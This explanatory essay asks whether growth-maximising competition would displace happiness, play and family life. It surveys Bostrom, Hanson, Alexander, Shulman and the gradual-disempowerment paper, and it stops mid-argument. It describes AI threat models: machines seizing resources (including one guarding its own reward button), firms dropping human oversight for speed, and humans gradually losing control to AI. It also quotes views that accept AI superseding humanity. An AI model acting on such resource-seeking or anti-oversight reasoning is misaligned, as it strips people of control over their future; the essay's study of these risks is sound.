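# Would maximising growth eliminate happiness, play and family life, and can such values be defended as ends in themselves?

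## Means, ends and what is meant by maximising growth

Whether a civilisation that grew as fast as it could would still have room for happiness, play and family life is a recurring question in writing about the far future. It also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), since machines might one day do most of the growing. Growth-maximising means putting every available resource to whatever most increases future resources or output. A ruler or a programmer could choose that as a goal. Competition could also bring it about without anyone's choosing it, if the people, firms or machines that grew fastest gradually took over from the rest. The feared result is displacement: the loss of a valued activity or experience because agents that do without it gain resources faster. (An agent is anything that acts on goals, so a company or a program can be one.)

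In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak among the things at risk. He compares them to holidays in a very intense job, where the employer allows just enough time off to keep people working, or none. Other writers expect such things to survive, because they need few resources or turn out to be useful, or because common rules could protect them. People also disagree about whether wanting a pleasure or attachment that contributes nothing to growth is a good enough reason to keep it, or is arbitrary in a way that wanting growth is not.

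### Ends and the means to them

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants only because it helps to bring about something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. You want chocolate, so you want to drive to a supermarket that has some, so you want to get into the car, so you want your keys in your pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the supermarket. You wanted the drive and the keys only as a means to the chocolate, so you take the keys out again and order a chocolate pizza by telephone.

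English hides this structure, because people use the word "want" for both kinds of value. Someone with a sister who has pneumonia wants to give her penicillin and wants to save her life. If he came to think that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. Yudkowsky separates the two wants with a small piece of decision theory. The agent assigns a utility U to each outcome O, and to each action A a probability of leading to each outcome. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility:

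EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes.

Suppose the brother assigns utility 1 to his sister living and 0 to her dying, and believes she will survive with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utilities are then 0.9 and 0.3, so he gives her the drug. U represents his terminal value, while the instrumental value of penicillin is represented entirely in P, his beliefs about what causes what. If the two probabilities were swapped, he would withhold the drug, although he would still value the same things.

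A terminal value need not override everything else. The brother would let his sister die if saving her meant that a black hole swallowed the Earth, but he would still value her life for its own sake. An agent also does not need a separate terminal value for each useful thing it does. An agent that cared only about leaving descendants would still eat, because it could see that it would leave none if it starved. Similarly, an agent that cared only about growth might well eat, rest or even play, but only for as long as those things contributed to growth.

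Suppose someone is asked why a busy and prosperous future should have any puppies, and answers "I like puppies". The answer could introduce an instrumental claim, such as that dogs guard houses and get their owners out for walks. Someone who wanted puppies only for those uses would accept a good burglar alarm and a treadmill instead. As a terminal claim, it means that the speaker would still want puppies in the world after something else had taken over all their uses, and has no further reason to give. Whether a chain of reasons may stop there is disputed, but someone who says "growth is good" can be asked the same question.

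The sentence also need not be about the speaker's own pleasure. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who insists that a mother never wants her son to be well, only to believe that he is, because the belief makes her happy. But a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and then she has no belief to enjoy. The philosopher then appeals to the feeling of importance she attached to the decision, but that describes the state of mind that made her act rather than the future she was trying to bring about. In the same way, a person may want there to be puppies, or may want the warm feeling that puppies give. If a drug could supply the feeling, a world with the drug and no dogs would satisfy only the second want. Similarly, a future could in principle keep happiness but lose family life.

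People are often unsure which of their values are terminal. Yudkowsky's example is gun control. Both sides want less crime and disagree about what reduces it, but less crime is itself mostly a means to human lives and happiness, and one side may also value freedom for its own sake. He tests a value by asking "would you do X if Y?" For growth, the question would be whether you would still want it if it never again led to anything else you cared about. Most people who favour economic growth would probably say no and class it as a means.

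A person's ends can also change. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the motives of very capable machines, Bostrom (2012) points out that someone who does not much care for children may decide to have a child while predicting that they will come to value that child for its own sake.

### Three things called growth

In the most familiar sense, maximising growth means maximising gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Spending on puppies counts towards GDP, from the breeder's fee to the vet's bill, but unpaid family care does not. A father who looks after his sick child at home adds nothing to GDP, but if he hires a nurse to do it, her wages count. Someone who cared only about this year's GDP would therefore not object to puppies, provided that people paid for them, and would always have a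 reason to turn family care into paid work, whether or not the children were better off.

Growth can also mean accumulating productive resources, such as machines, buildings, skills, knowledge and anything else that raises what can be made later. Puppies do much worse on this measure. Dog food counts as output, but a household can't spend the same money on tools or training. Family life counts only in part, since raising a child is partly an investment in a future worker and partly a way for parents to spend their time.

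Growth can also mean expanding control over matter and energy, which is what writers on the far future usually have in mind. Bostrom describes an agent that can build self-replicating spacecraft and so needs only one successful probe to begin colonising a large part of the observable universe. Its infrastructure would spread outwards in a sphere at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe carried everything else out of reach. Because nothing travels faster than light, the resources inside the sphere could increase at most as a power of elapsed time, so control over matter could not keep compounding at a fixed percentage a year, as economists are used to seeing output do.

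An agent can extend its reach while running down its stock of resources, which is growth in one sense and decline in another. Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" agents, which care about growing and consuming as fast as possible and have no further use for what they take. Such an agent might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

Those who defend growth as a means to other goods usually have ordinary economic growth in mind. For example, an essay on the book *Stubborn Attachments* in Cato Unbound, an online journal of debate, recommends maximising growth because richer societies give people better access to books, travel and discovery, and it counts truth, beauty and justice as goods alongside happiness. Those who fear that growth would displace human values mean accumulation, or expansion into space, by agents that reinvest everything they gain. Their critics tend to accept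 that picture but argue that a small share of such vast resources would be enough to preserve those values.

The people who treat growth as something close to an end in itself are harder to classify. In the 2026 recording *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, the podcaster Liron Shapira questions a writer known as Lumpenspace, who wants technology to advance fast. Lumpenspace wants more intelligence, and distinguishes himself from fellow accelerationists who start from thermodynamics, and so from energy.

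What counts as evidence depends on which meaning of "maximising growth" is used. The countries whose output has risen over the past two centuries consumed most of what they produced, so their record shows what growth did to family life and leisure under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence about agents that reinvest everything, and an optimist who cites it against Carlsmith's locusts has not yet answered the argument.

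### Shared means and unrestricted ends

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different ends would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers three unrelated goals a machine might have: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping its own reward button pressed. Factories would help with all three, because they can make computers, diamonds, or walls and weapons to guard the button. Bostrom's list of shared means also includes better technology, greater intelligence and the protection of one's present goals. He argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, for instance to build stronger defences. The claim covers a wide range of goals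 and situations, but not all. An agent may have no reason to expand if space travel takes too many resources or if others have already taken everything. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, divides the argument into two premises: an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. He accepts the first but argues that the second fails on the leading philosophical accounts of what "promoting" a goal is.

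If the convergence claim is broadly right, then growth, in the sense of control over resources, is about the best example of something wanted as a means. Someone who loves puppies and someone who makes paperclips would both have reason to pursue it, until they began using those resources for puppies or paperclips. Their behaviour might look identical for a very long time, but that wouldn't show that either wanted growth for its own sake.

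The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he allows for minor exceptions, such as a mind too simple to store a complicated goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work, argues for the claim by supposing that aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so there could be an agent that did the same reasoning unpaid because it wanted paperclips. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely, and Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy to give a machine any goal one chooses. Which minds come to exist depends on who builds them and which kinds prosper afterwards, so someone who accepts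 the thesis can consistently expect competition to leave only agents devoted to growth. Some accelerationists, including Lumpenspace, reject the thesis outright.

### Will, must and no loss

Writers on this subject often fail to separate three claims: that growth will displace human values, that it must, and that it would be no loss if it did. In the conversation with Shapira, Lumpenspace makes all three kinds of claim within a few minutes. He puts the chance that no biological humans will remain at perhaps 30%. He argues that anyone who chooses to increase something other than intelligence "will be out-competed". And he says that he is fine with our being superseded, even by minds whose world would look horrible to us. The 30% is a forecast about human bodies, which might disappear while some human values lived on. In the argument about competition, he is claiming that displacement must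 happen. Neither claim supports his judgement that the outcome is fine, which depends on a further belief that the successors would create far more value than exists now.

The claim that growth will displace happiness, play or family life is a prediction, which can be held with more or less confidence. Historical records and models of how competing populations change both bear on it. The claim that growth must displace them is stronger, because it means that no workable arrangement could keep them while growth continued. The usual argument for this stronger claim is based on selection, the process by which types that grow or copy themselves faster come to make up more of the whole, so that any value that slows growth puts those who keep it at a disadvantage. Modelling is especially useful here, because a single stable arrangement in which the value survives alongside growth would refute the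 claim. Even then, the prediction could come true, because people may fail to adopt a rule that would have saved what they cared about, as they often do with fisheries.

The claim that nothing would be lost is an ethical one. Carlsmith starts from the point that power and goodness are different concepts, however they turn out to be connected in practice. Arbital makes a related point with David Hume's observation that a statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is only if the premises also include an "ought" or a "better". If a paperclip maker took over the galaxy, that would show that its methods worked, but not that paperclips were worth having. The same applies to an agent that took over by growing, and to human beings if they prevailed.

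Someone could think that the loss of family life is unavoidable and terrible, or that it is very unlikely and would not matter. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Earth A Status Report*, expects evolution to go on changing his descendants, "including as needed their values", and says he accepts this. Expecting such a change and accepting it require separate arguments.

Facts can still matter to the ethical claim, as facts about penicillin matter to the brother. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls privileging human values over those of AIs "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. He would give AIs that do not share our aims some control of the future, much as we do with our children. But he also expects such AIs to think much as we do in various relevant ways. Someone who agreed with him only because of that expectation would have to reconsider if the AIs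 turned out to be more like locusts, and could do so without changing what they valued for its own sake.

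## The case that growth crowds out everything that does not pay

The basic argument that growth crowds out other values is that money spent on a party can't also be spent on a machine. If an economy grew as fast as it could, people would hold only those parties that made workers more productive. A government that had chosen such an economy could change its mind, but if competition had produced it, perhaps nobody would have the power to stop it.

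### Pursuing growth on purpose

Suppose that an economy produces A units of output a year for each unit of capital, where capital means anything it uses to produce more. People reinvest a share s of the output and consume the rest, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. The growth rate is then

g = sA − δ.

With A = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, 100 units of capital produce 15 units in a year, while 5 units wear out. If people reinvest 60% of output, they add 9 units and lose 5, so the economy grows by 4% and they have 6 units left to enjoy. If they reinvest everything, the economy grows by 10% and they have nothing left.

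The food and rest that workers need to keep producing count as investment here, so nobody has to starve. But growth is fastest when people get nothing beyond that, whatever the values of A and δ. After 50 years, the economy that reinvested everything would have about 117 times its original capital, compared with about 7 times for the other. Someone who wanted growth as a means could save hard for those 50 years and then start spending. But full reinvestment gives the fastest growth in year 50 just as it did in year 1, so someone who wanted growth for its own sake would never start.

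The mathematician John von Neumann published a much more general model in 1937. His economy has many goods and many processes, each of which turns some goods into others in fixed proportions. He treated the necessities that workers consume as inputs, much like fuel, and assumed that people reinvest all income beyond those necessities. He proved that the economy has an equilibrium in which it expands at the highest steady rate its technology allows.

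A farm shows how much depends on that treatment of workers. Suppose that 60 tonnes of grain for seed and 40 tonnes to feed the workers yield a harvest of 110 tonnes, so that the farm can grow by 10% a year. If the workers also got 5 tonnes to brew beer, the same harvest would require 105 tonnes, and growth would fall to about 4.8%. In von Neumann's model, a good has a price of zero if the economy makes more of it than its processes can use. A puppy that was not an input to anything would therefore have a price of zero, while its food would still cost something, so the breeder would make a loss and close. Guard dogs might still be bred, because they are useful in production. Von Neumann was studying whether an equilibrium exists, not recommending that anyone live like this.

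The economist Edmund Phelps showed in 1961 that a country can save too much even if all it cares about is future consumption. He assumed that capital has diminishing returns, so that each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Extra saving then raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, which depends on population and technology. Leaving technical progress aside, let k be capital per worker, f(k) output per worker and n the growth rate of the workforce. Consumption per worker is highest in the long run when

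f′(k) = n + δ.

At that point, which Phelps called the golden rule, one more unit of capital adds just enough output to replace what wears out and equip new workers. Beyond it, each extra machine takes more output to maintain than it produces.

Suppose, as textbooks often do, that output per worker rises with the cube root of capital per worker. Long-run consumption is then highest at a saving rate of one third. A country that always saved 60% would end up with about 34% more output per worker than one that saved a third, but would consume about a fifth less. At a saving rate of 90%, it would have 64% more output and consume about three-quarters less. In either case, its people could consume more immediately and in every later year by saving less.

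Phelps's result gives people a reason to stop accumulating at some point if they want output for what people can do with it. It gives no such reason to someone who wants accumulation itself or needs it to keep up with a rival.

### When nobody chooses it

Imagine two groups that start with equal resources, and suppose that resources in productive use grow at a rate g. One group puts everything it has to productive use. The other keeps a fraction c in things that bring no return, such as flower gardens and puppies, and so grows at only (1 − c)g. After a time t, the size of the second group relative to the first is

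exp((1 − c)gt) / exp(gt) = exp(−cgt).

With g = 5% a year and c = 20%, the puppy lovers' share of all resources falls from a half to 1% in about 460 years. If the economy doubled every month, the same fall would take about 33 months. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because real groups trade, intermarry, copy each other and pass laws. A group that spent only 1% of its resources on puppies would still fall to a 1% share in about 9,200 years, if growth could continue for that long, so people who worry about selection are not reassured when a value uses few resources.

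The puppy lovers would still get richer. After 460 years of 4% annual growth, they would have nearly 100 million times what they started with. Whether they have lost anything depends on what it means to be outcompeted, and Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two meanings. His "eudaemonic agents" keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake, even if this makes them somewhat less competitive. They might lose their resources to fitter rivals and become extinct, as species usually do. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept shrinking.

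The calculation supports only the second outcome. Extinction would also require the full reinvestors to take what the others own. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could hold on to their property for ever against far more powerful neighbours. That seems reasonable, but it is a claim about law and force, which the calculation doesn't cover. He also argues that the shrinking share would be a disaster even if nobody stole anything, because the space, sunlight and matter that the maximisers used could have supported worthwhile lives. This is a much higher standard than survival, and someone who would be content with one galaxy full of happy families, whatever filled the others, could accept the calculation without alarm. Bostrom also allows that agents without any inner life could sometimes do good on balance. For example, robots that owned property might reduce the eudaemonic share of resources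 but increase the total so much that eudaemonic agents had more than before.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could remove what people value, even without a disaster or a loss of technology. Both are easiest to imagine with emulations, hypothetical software copies of human brains that can work and be duplicated.

In Bostrom's scenario of the mindless outsourcers, engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An emulation that needs to do its accounts buys time on a specialist arithmetic module and gives up its own ability to do arithmetic. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to scan its goals and manage its life. Some emulations prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but more efficient emulations gradually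 outcompete them. The result could be a rich and very complicated society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to corporations, which most people value only for what they do for the human beings in them. He wouldn't mind machines replacing biological humans if the machines had experiences and a welfare of their own.

How likely this is depends partly on engineering. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module made to fit it, so the most efficient unit might be roughly the size of a human mind. Bostrom raises this possibility but sees no strong reason to count on it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains.

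In the scenario Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. His list of things people do for their own sake includes humour, love, games, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport. A taste for these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it will not necessarily be useful later. The fittest way of life might be constant drudgery, aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Family life looks especially vulnerable. A copied emulation is an adult from the start, so a population that reproduced by copying would have no children to bring up.

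Long competition has produced creatures who play, fall in love and look after their children, but Bostrom argues that this record is less reassuring than it seems. He calls the belief that evolution will keep leading in good directions the Panglossian view. If life went badly on almost every planet where it began, the few observers who existed to look back would still see a history of success. And even if progress so far was nearly inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last.

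Bostrom's main reason for thinking that they may not is that human beings are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, where natural selection has not yet adapted our desires to our present surroundings. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could, but hardly any men do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that people would evolve a direct desire for offspring, or a deep dislike of contraception. Culture might raise birth rates sooner. For example, the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman.

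Bostrom argues that average incomes are rising for now because the economy grows faster than the population. People could reverse that if they wanted many more children, but biology would slow them down, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes many years to mature. Emulations would have no such limits, and Bostrom thinks their numbers could double within days, faster than any economy could grow. A welfare programme that guaranteed every emulation an income and let all of them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

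The Hutterite figures show that a culture can keep its birth rate very high in a modern country, but not that it will take over. That depends on how many of its children stay and on what everyone else does. Bostrom does not claim that either of his scenarios will happen. He says we have no strong reason to believe or reject the assumption that competition leads to them by default, so his paper gives less support to the claim that they must happen than people who cite it sometimes suppose.

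### Wages and the dream time

Hanson also sees present comfort as an exception. In his 2009 essay *This Is the Dream Time*, he suggested that our descendants will remember our era as a brief period when people were rich enough to hold beliefs and keep habits that did nothing for their survival. Revisiting the essay in *Dreamtime Drift*, he says that our distant ancestors and distant descendants both belong to worlds with slower growth, incomes closer to subsistence and more adaptive behaviour.

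Hanson applies a standard argument about wages to emulations, in work that began with an article in 1994 and led to his book *The Age of Em*. If an emulated accountant earns 100 a month and the computer she runs on costs 10, anyone who can copy her makes a profit of 90 a month on each copy. As people make more copies, more accountants compete for the same work and the wage falls. Copying remains profitable until the wage is only just above 10. Human beings could not live on that, so they would depend on whatever property they owned.

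This argument holds even if few people want many copies of themselves. If a thousand accountants refused and one accepted, her copies could fill every vacancy, and the wage would fall for the others as well. A law against copying could prevent this, but firms would have reason to move to places without the law. Emulations on these wages could afford only what kept them productive (whether they would enjoy their work is a separate question). Hanson thinks such an economy might double every month or so. At that speed, the share in the earlier illustration would fall to 1% in less than three years instead of several centuries.

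Hanson accepts that competition will change his descendants' values, so his forecast is at least not a product of the fear that often goes with such predictions. In *Earth A Status Report*, he predicts that our descendants will come to value reproduction directly and in the abstract, relatively soon on an evolutionary timescale. After that, they would never again need to change their values to fit a changing world. Reproduction would then displace other ends, and even singing to a child would become only a means to it.

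### Meditations on Moloch

Hanson wrote that piece in reply to *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that has become the best-known popular version of the argument. Alexander takes the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He uses it to describe how people who each respond sensibly to their own situation can produce a result that all of them hate.

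One of his examples is an island with plenty of food, where the first rats to arrive have time to make art. They multiply until there is barely enough to eat. A sect of rats then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of them die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out. Alexander generalises that when people compete for one thing and find that they can get more of it by giving up something else they value, those who give it up do better. Soon everyone has given it up, so nobody is ahead any longer.

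In another example, parents compete for houses near good schools, and a couple with two incomes can outbid a couple with one. Once most couples have a second income, house prices rise to match, and each family gets about the same house as before but has less time at home with its children. Alexander took this from an existing argument about American families. It is questionable as history, since many women wanted careers for other reasons.

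The rats and the parents lose what they value in different ways. The artists among the rats die and others replace them, while the parents change their behaviour because they can't afford to hold out. Behaviour can change within a few years, whereas replacement takes generations, but changed behaviour is also easier to reverse. Parents who still want to be at home might go back if house prices fell or the law limited working hours. The descendants of the rats who gave up art might not want it even if food became plentiful again.

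Alexander also gives four reasons why things are not already much worse. Some populations have more resources than they need for now. Physical limits make some kinds of ruthlessness unprofitable, because exhausted workers produce less. Firms and politicians often have to please customers and voters to win. And people can coordinate, through governments, customs and agreements, to stop competition that hurts all of them. He worries that technology weakens these protections. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers well enough that they will come to work, but only until someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply.

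As Hanson points out, Alexander has no proof, from data or theory, that competition will make our descendants give up everything they value. Hanson later added that many readers take the essay to mean only that bad equilibria are bad. The examples vary widely, and some, such as Americans' low opinion of Congress, involve no selection against anyone's values. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, another reply, objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and suggests that niceness could win if people were only 95% selfish. That may well be enough to escape many everyday traps, where a little goodwill makes an agreement possible. It helps less against selection, because if some people gave 5% of their resources to others and got nothing back, while the rest gave nothing, the generous would shrink as a share of the whole, just as the puppy lovers did.

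### When the economy no longer needs people

Emulations may never exist, but a similar argument applies to ordinary AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they depend on people to function. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people have money to buy coffee because they can do useful work. If AI did that work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and producers would have less reason to care what people want to drink.

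This could happen without machines rebelling. A firm that insists on human oversight makes decisions more slowly than a rival without it, and may lose its customers. Students who expect machines to take over a profession stop training for it, which makes the machines more necessary. Governments have had reason to educate citizens and extend their rights because they needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and cooperate willingly. A state that could tax AI companies instead would have less reason to do so. People might try to use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of that money on influencing it.

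Family life and friendship could also suffer because people might give them up for AI companions, which are more convenient. Kulveit and colleagues note that most people do not get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from other people, and that AI companions can supply something like it. Some people already have AI romantic partners. In the puppy lovers calculation, a valued activity declined because it slowed the growth of the people who kept it. With AI companions, growth would play a part mainly through the companies that had an incentive to sell them.

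Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment, which are close to Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but almost all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. They compare the future of human culture to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The change might be hard to foresee. In a simplified model they present, wages rise as automation advances and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

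In this version of the argument, humans are the expense that brings no return. An economy that has to feed, house and entertain people who produce nothing will grow more slowly than one that doesn't, just as a household with puppies saves less than one without.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from "no longer needed" to "no longer provided for". Pensioners and small children already consume without working, and governments go on supporting them. But pensioners can vote and children have parents who work, so this does not show how a state would treat a population that contributed nothing. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen an economy or a culture without human participation, so their claim is hard to confirm or refute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted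 progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still better or cheaper at some important kinds of work, most of the argument would no longer apply.

### What "must" requires

These arguments give reason to take the possibility of displacement seriously. But an argument from selection can show that growth must displace happiness, play and family life only if five premises are all true.

1. Variation. Some agents must be willing to do without the valued thing, or new ones must keep appearing. If everyone took the same holidays, nobody would fall behind by taking them. Bostrom finds this premise easy to grant, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure. He adds that perfect copying would not be enough to prevent new types from appearing, since a mind can also change as it learns.

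2. Faithful inheritance. The descendants of agents who do without the valued thing must mostly do without it too. In the example with g = 5% and c = 20%, the puppy lovers lose ground at 1% a year. Suppose that half of one percent of the full reinvestors' resources passed each year to heirs or converts who took up puppies again. The two groups would then stay at half each for ever. Human children often reject their parents' way of life, so this premise is doubtful for human families. It is much more plausible for exact copies of software.

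3. A real cost. The valued thing must slow growth even after counting everything it contributes. A holiday that makes someone work better for the rest of the year may cost nothing overall. And to support "must", the cost has to remain under every technology and way of organising work that agents could adopt.

4. No effective restraint. No law, tax, custom or agreement may cancel the advantage of giving the thing up. Bostrom argues that a single country could not provide such a restraint for long, because countries that cared only about output would overtake it, and that only a singleton could (his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level). For the puppy lovers to become extinct, and not just a small minority, their property rights must also fail.

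5. Enough time. Selection needs a great deal of growth, however many years that takes. By the time the group with c = 20% has fallen to a 1% share, the full reinvestors have multiplied their resources about 9.5 billion times, whether this took 460 years or 33 months. With c = 1%, they would have to multiply them by a number with 200 digits, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. If resources mean matter and energy, then a difference in growth rates could never reduce such a group to 1%. The full reinvestors would have to take its resources by force, or go on replacing its members after growth had stopped.

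## The case that patience or common rules can protect human values

Selection can remove a value only if holding it is a disadvantage in competition. Writers on the far future have proposed two ways to avoid that disadvantage. Patient agents would compete as hard as anyone until the competition was over, and only then use what they had won for happiness, play and families. Common rules would protect these things sooner by cancelling the advantage of giving them up, but someone would have to enforce the rules on every serious competitor. If either strategy could work, growth would not have to displace human values, although it still might.

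### Racing first and living later

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi attributes the argument from patience to Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future and published it in 2012. Shulman imagined two civilisations that begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time, from places near each other. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people living rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to win, nearly all the resources within reach would be wasted. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could put off creating happy lives until they had arrived at the most distant galaxies they could reach.

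The fastest way to spread is probably to send self-replicating probes, which travel to a star, build more probes from what they find there and send those on. Each probe needs engines, fuel, shielding and manufacturing equipment. It also needs a computer with star maps and technical knowledge, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman estimated that an instruction to pursue welfare once the race to spread is over might increase this data by a billionth. A dog's genome takes up about 600 megabytes, less than a billionth of one exabyte, so a probe could carry the genome instead of live dogs.

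The data store would be only a small part of the probe. If it made up a thousandth of the mass, the instruction would add a trillionth to the total, and Shulman thought the probe might lose about the same fraction of its speed. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind, about four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Meteorite impacts, exploding stars and the uneven spacing of stars would affect who arrived first far more.

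The race has an end, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to catch them. Shulman put the radius of the reachable region at no more than a few billion light-years, so a tiny handicap can't compound for ever. If the region had no limit, even a handicap of a trillionth would eventually decide the race. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

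Shulman also argued that the instruction would survive copying. Living things copy their genes with errors, and selection acts on the errors. Computers can store several copies of a file and compare them to find errors. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, two of them will be wrong there only about three times in a trillion. More copies and better error-correcting codes would reduce the rate much further.

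The race to colonise space could itself still destroy a great deal. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes a wave of colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" around stars, where they grow colonies and launch more seeds. Unless someone can enforce property rights in stars nobody has reached, selection should eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, because only those who maintain the highest sustainable average speed will stay near it. Hanson uses this to predict how long colonists will stay at each oasis and how many seeds they will launch, without knowing their tastes.

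Colonists like these would use whatever helped them go faster. Shulman's examples include taking solar systems apart to build rockets that have one chance in ten trillion of reaching the frontier. Locusts left behind the frontier would keep doing this for as long as it might help. Eudaimonians would do some of it early on, when a small gain in speed could win many more galaxies than it used up. They would stop as the universe filled up, because there would be less left to win and no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

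This could save about half of the galaxies a civilisation reaches, even if it burns everything in the first four-fifths of the journey. If galaxies were evenly spread through a sphere, about half of them would lie in the outermost fifth of its radius. This estimate ignores the expansion of the universe and assumes that the Eudaimonians can tell when the race is nearly over.

### What patience requires

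Hanson accepted much of Shulman's argument. He agreed that a group which controlled a large part of the frontier at the start could control a large part of whatever remained unburned at the end. But it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use its oases for other purposes only after they had fallen too far behind the frontier to make a difference there. Hanson added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

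That is a good answer about the probe, but it is less convincing about the voters, companies or governments that would have to pay for the launch. Someone who wants to see his own grandchildren happy gains nothing from happy lives in a distant galaxy five billion years from now.

Hanson's condition about the start of the race is just as important, because patience lets a group keep its share but doesn't enlarge it. If Locusts launched nine probes in every ten, they would end up with roughly nine-tenths of the galaxies. Shulman thought Locusts would struggle to raise an expedition, since few people would want to pay for replicators that only replicate. Backers of probes with a further purpose could expect defence, scientific information or, from nearby stars, resources sent home. This seems right about people as they are now, but it would be little reassurance if competition on Earth had already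 produced a population that cared only about expansion.

Error correction protects the wording of an instruction, but a probe that can settle a galaxy will also have to learn, and it may come to understand "worthwhile lives" differently from the people who launched it. How much this matters depends partly on the number of generations of probes. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations in which to act. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, contrasts this with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's model of long-range settlement, which needs only a few generations. They have argued that one solar system could supply enough material and energy to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. Changes of purpose would then have few opportunities to spread. But they did not design their model for speed, and competition might lead colonists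 to settle differently.

The Eudaimonians would also have to keep what they had won. If attackers could easily take a galaxy from people who had stopped to enjoy it, the race would become an arms race, with no safe time to stop. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are very large. He allowed that the need for defence might prevent some very long plans, such as drawing energy slowly from a star system over trillions of years, but its owners could then use the energy quickly and have their happy lives sooner. Whether they would have time depends on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack over such distances, which is unknown.

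Even if all of this went well, patience would save value only after the race. The galaxies that the Eudaimonians burned during it would be gone. If their probes could feel anything, billions of years of travel might contain more misery than pleasure, although Shulman pointed out that probes would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computing. In a race between economies on Earth, patient people would have to live much like the joyless workers in Bostrom's scenario until their rivals gave up. A couple who put off having children until other couples stop competing for houses may by then be too old to have them. A probe can store a description of family life for a billion years, but a population that had gone without family life for ten generations would have to relearn it from the description.

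Things would be better if only the frontier had to race. In 1998 Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked Hanson whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. People could then live well at home while their probes raced. Hanson doubted that this would last very long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to see. He also suggested that a wave of colonists might already have passed our part of space without staying long. If it could pass the Sun and leave the planets in place, a race for speed does not have to consume everything on its route.

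### Copying a rival's plan

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has applied similar reasoning, borrowed from game theory, to competition between people and machines. Suppose two players take turns in a symmetrical game where an extra move can never hurt, and the second player has a sure way to win. The first player could make any move and then follow the same method. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a sure way to win.

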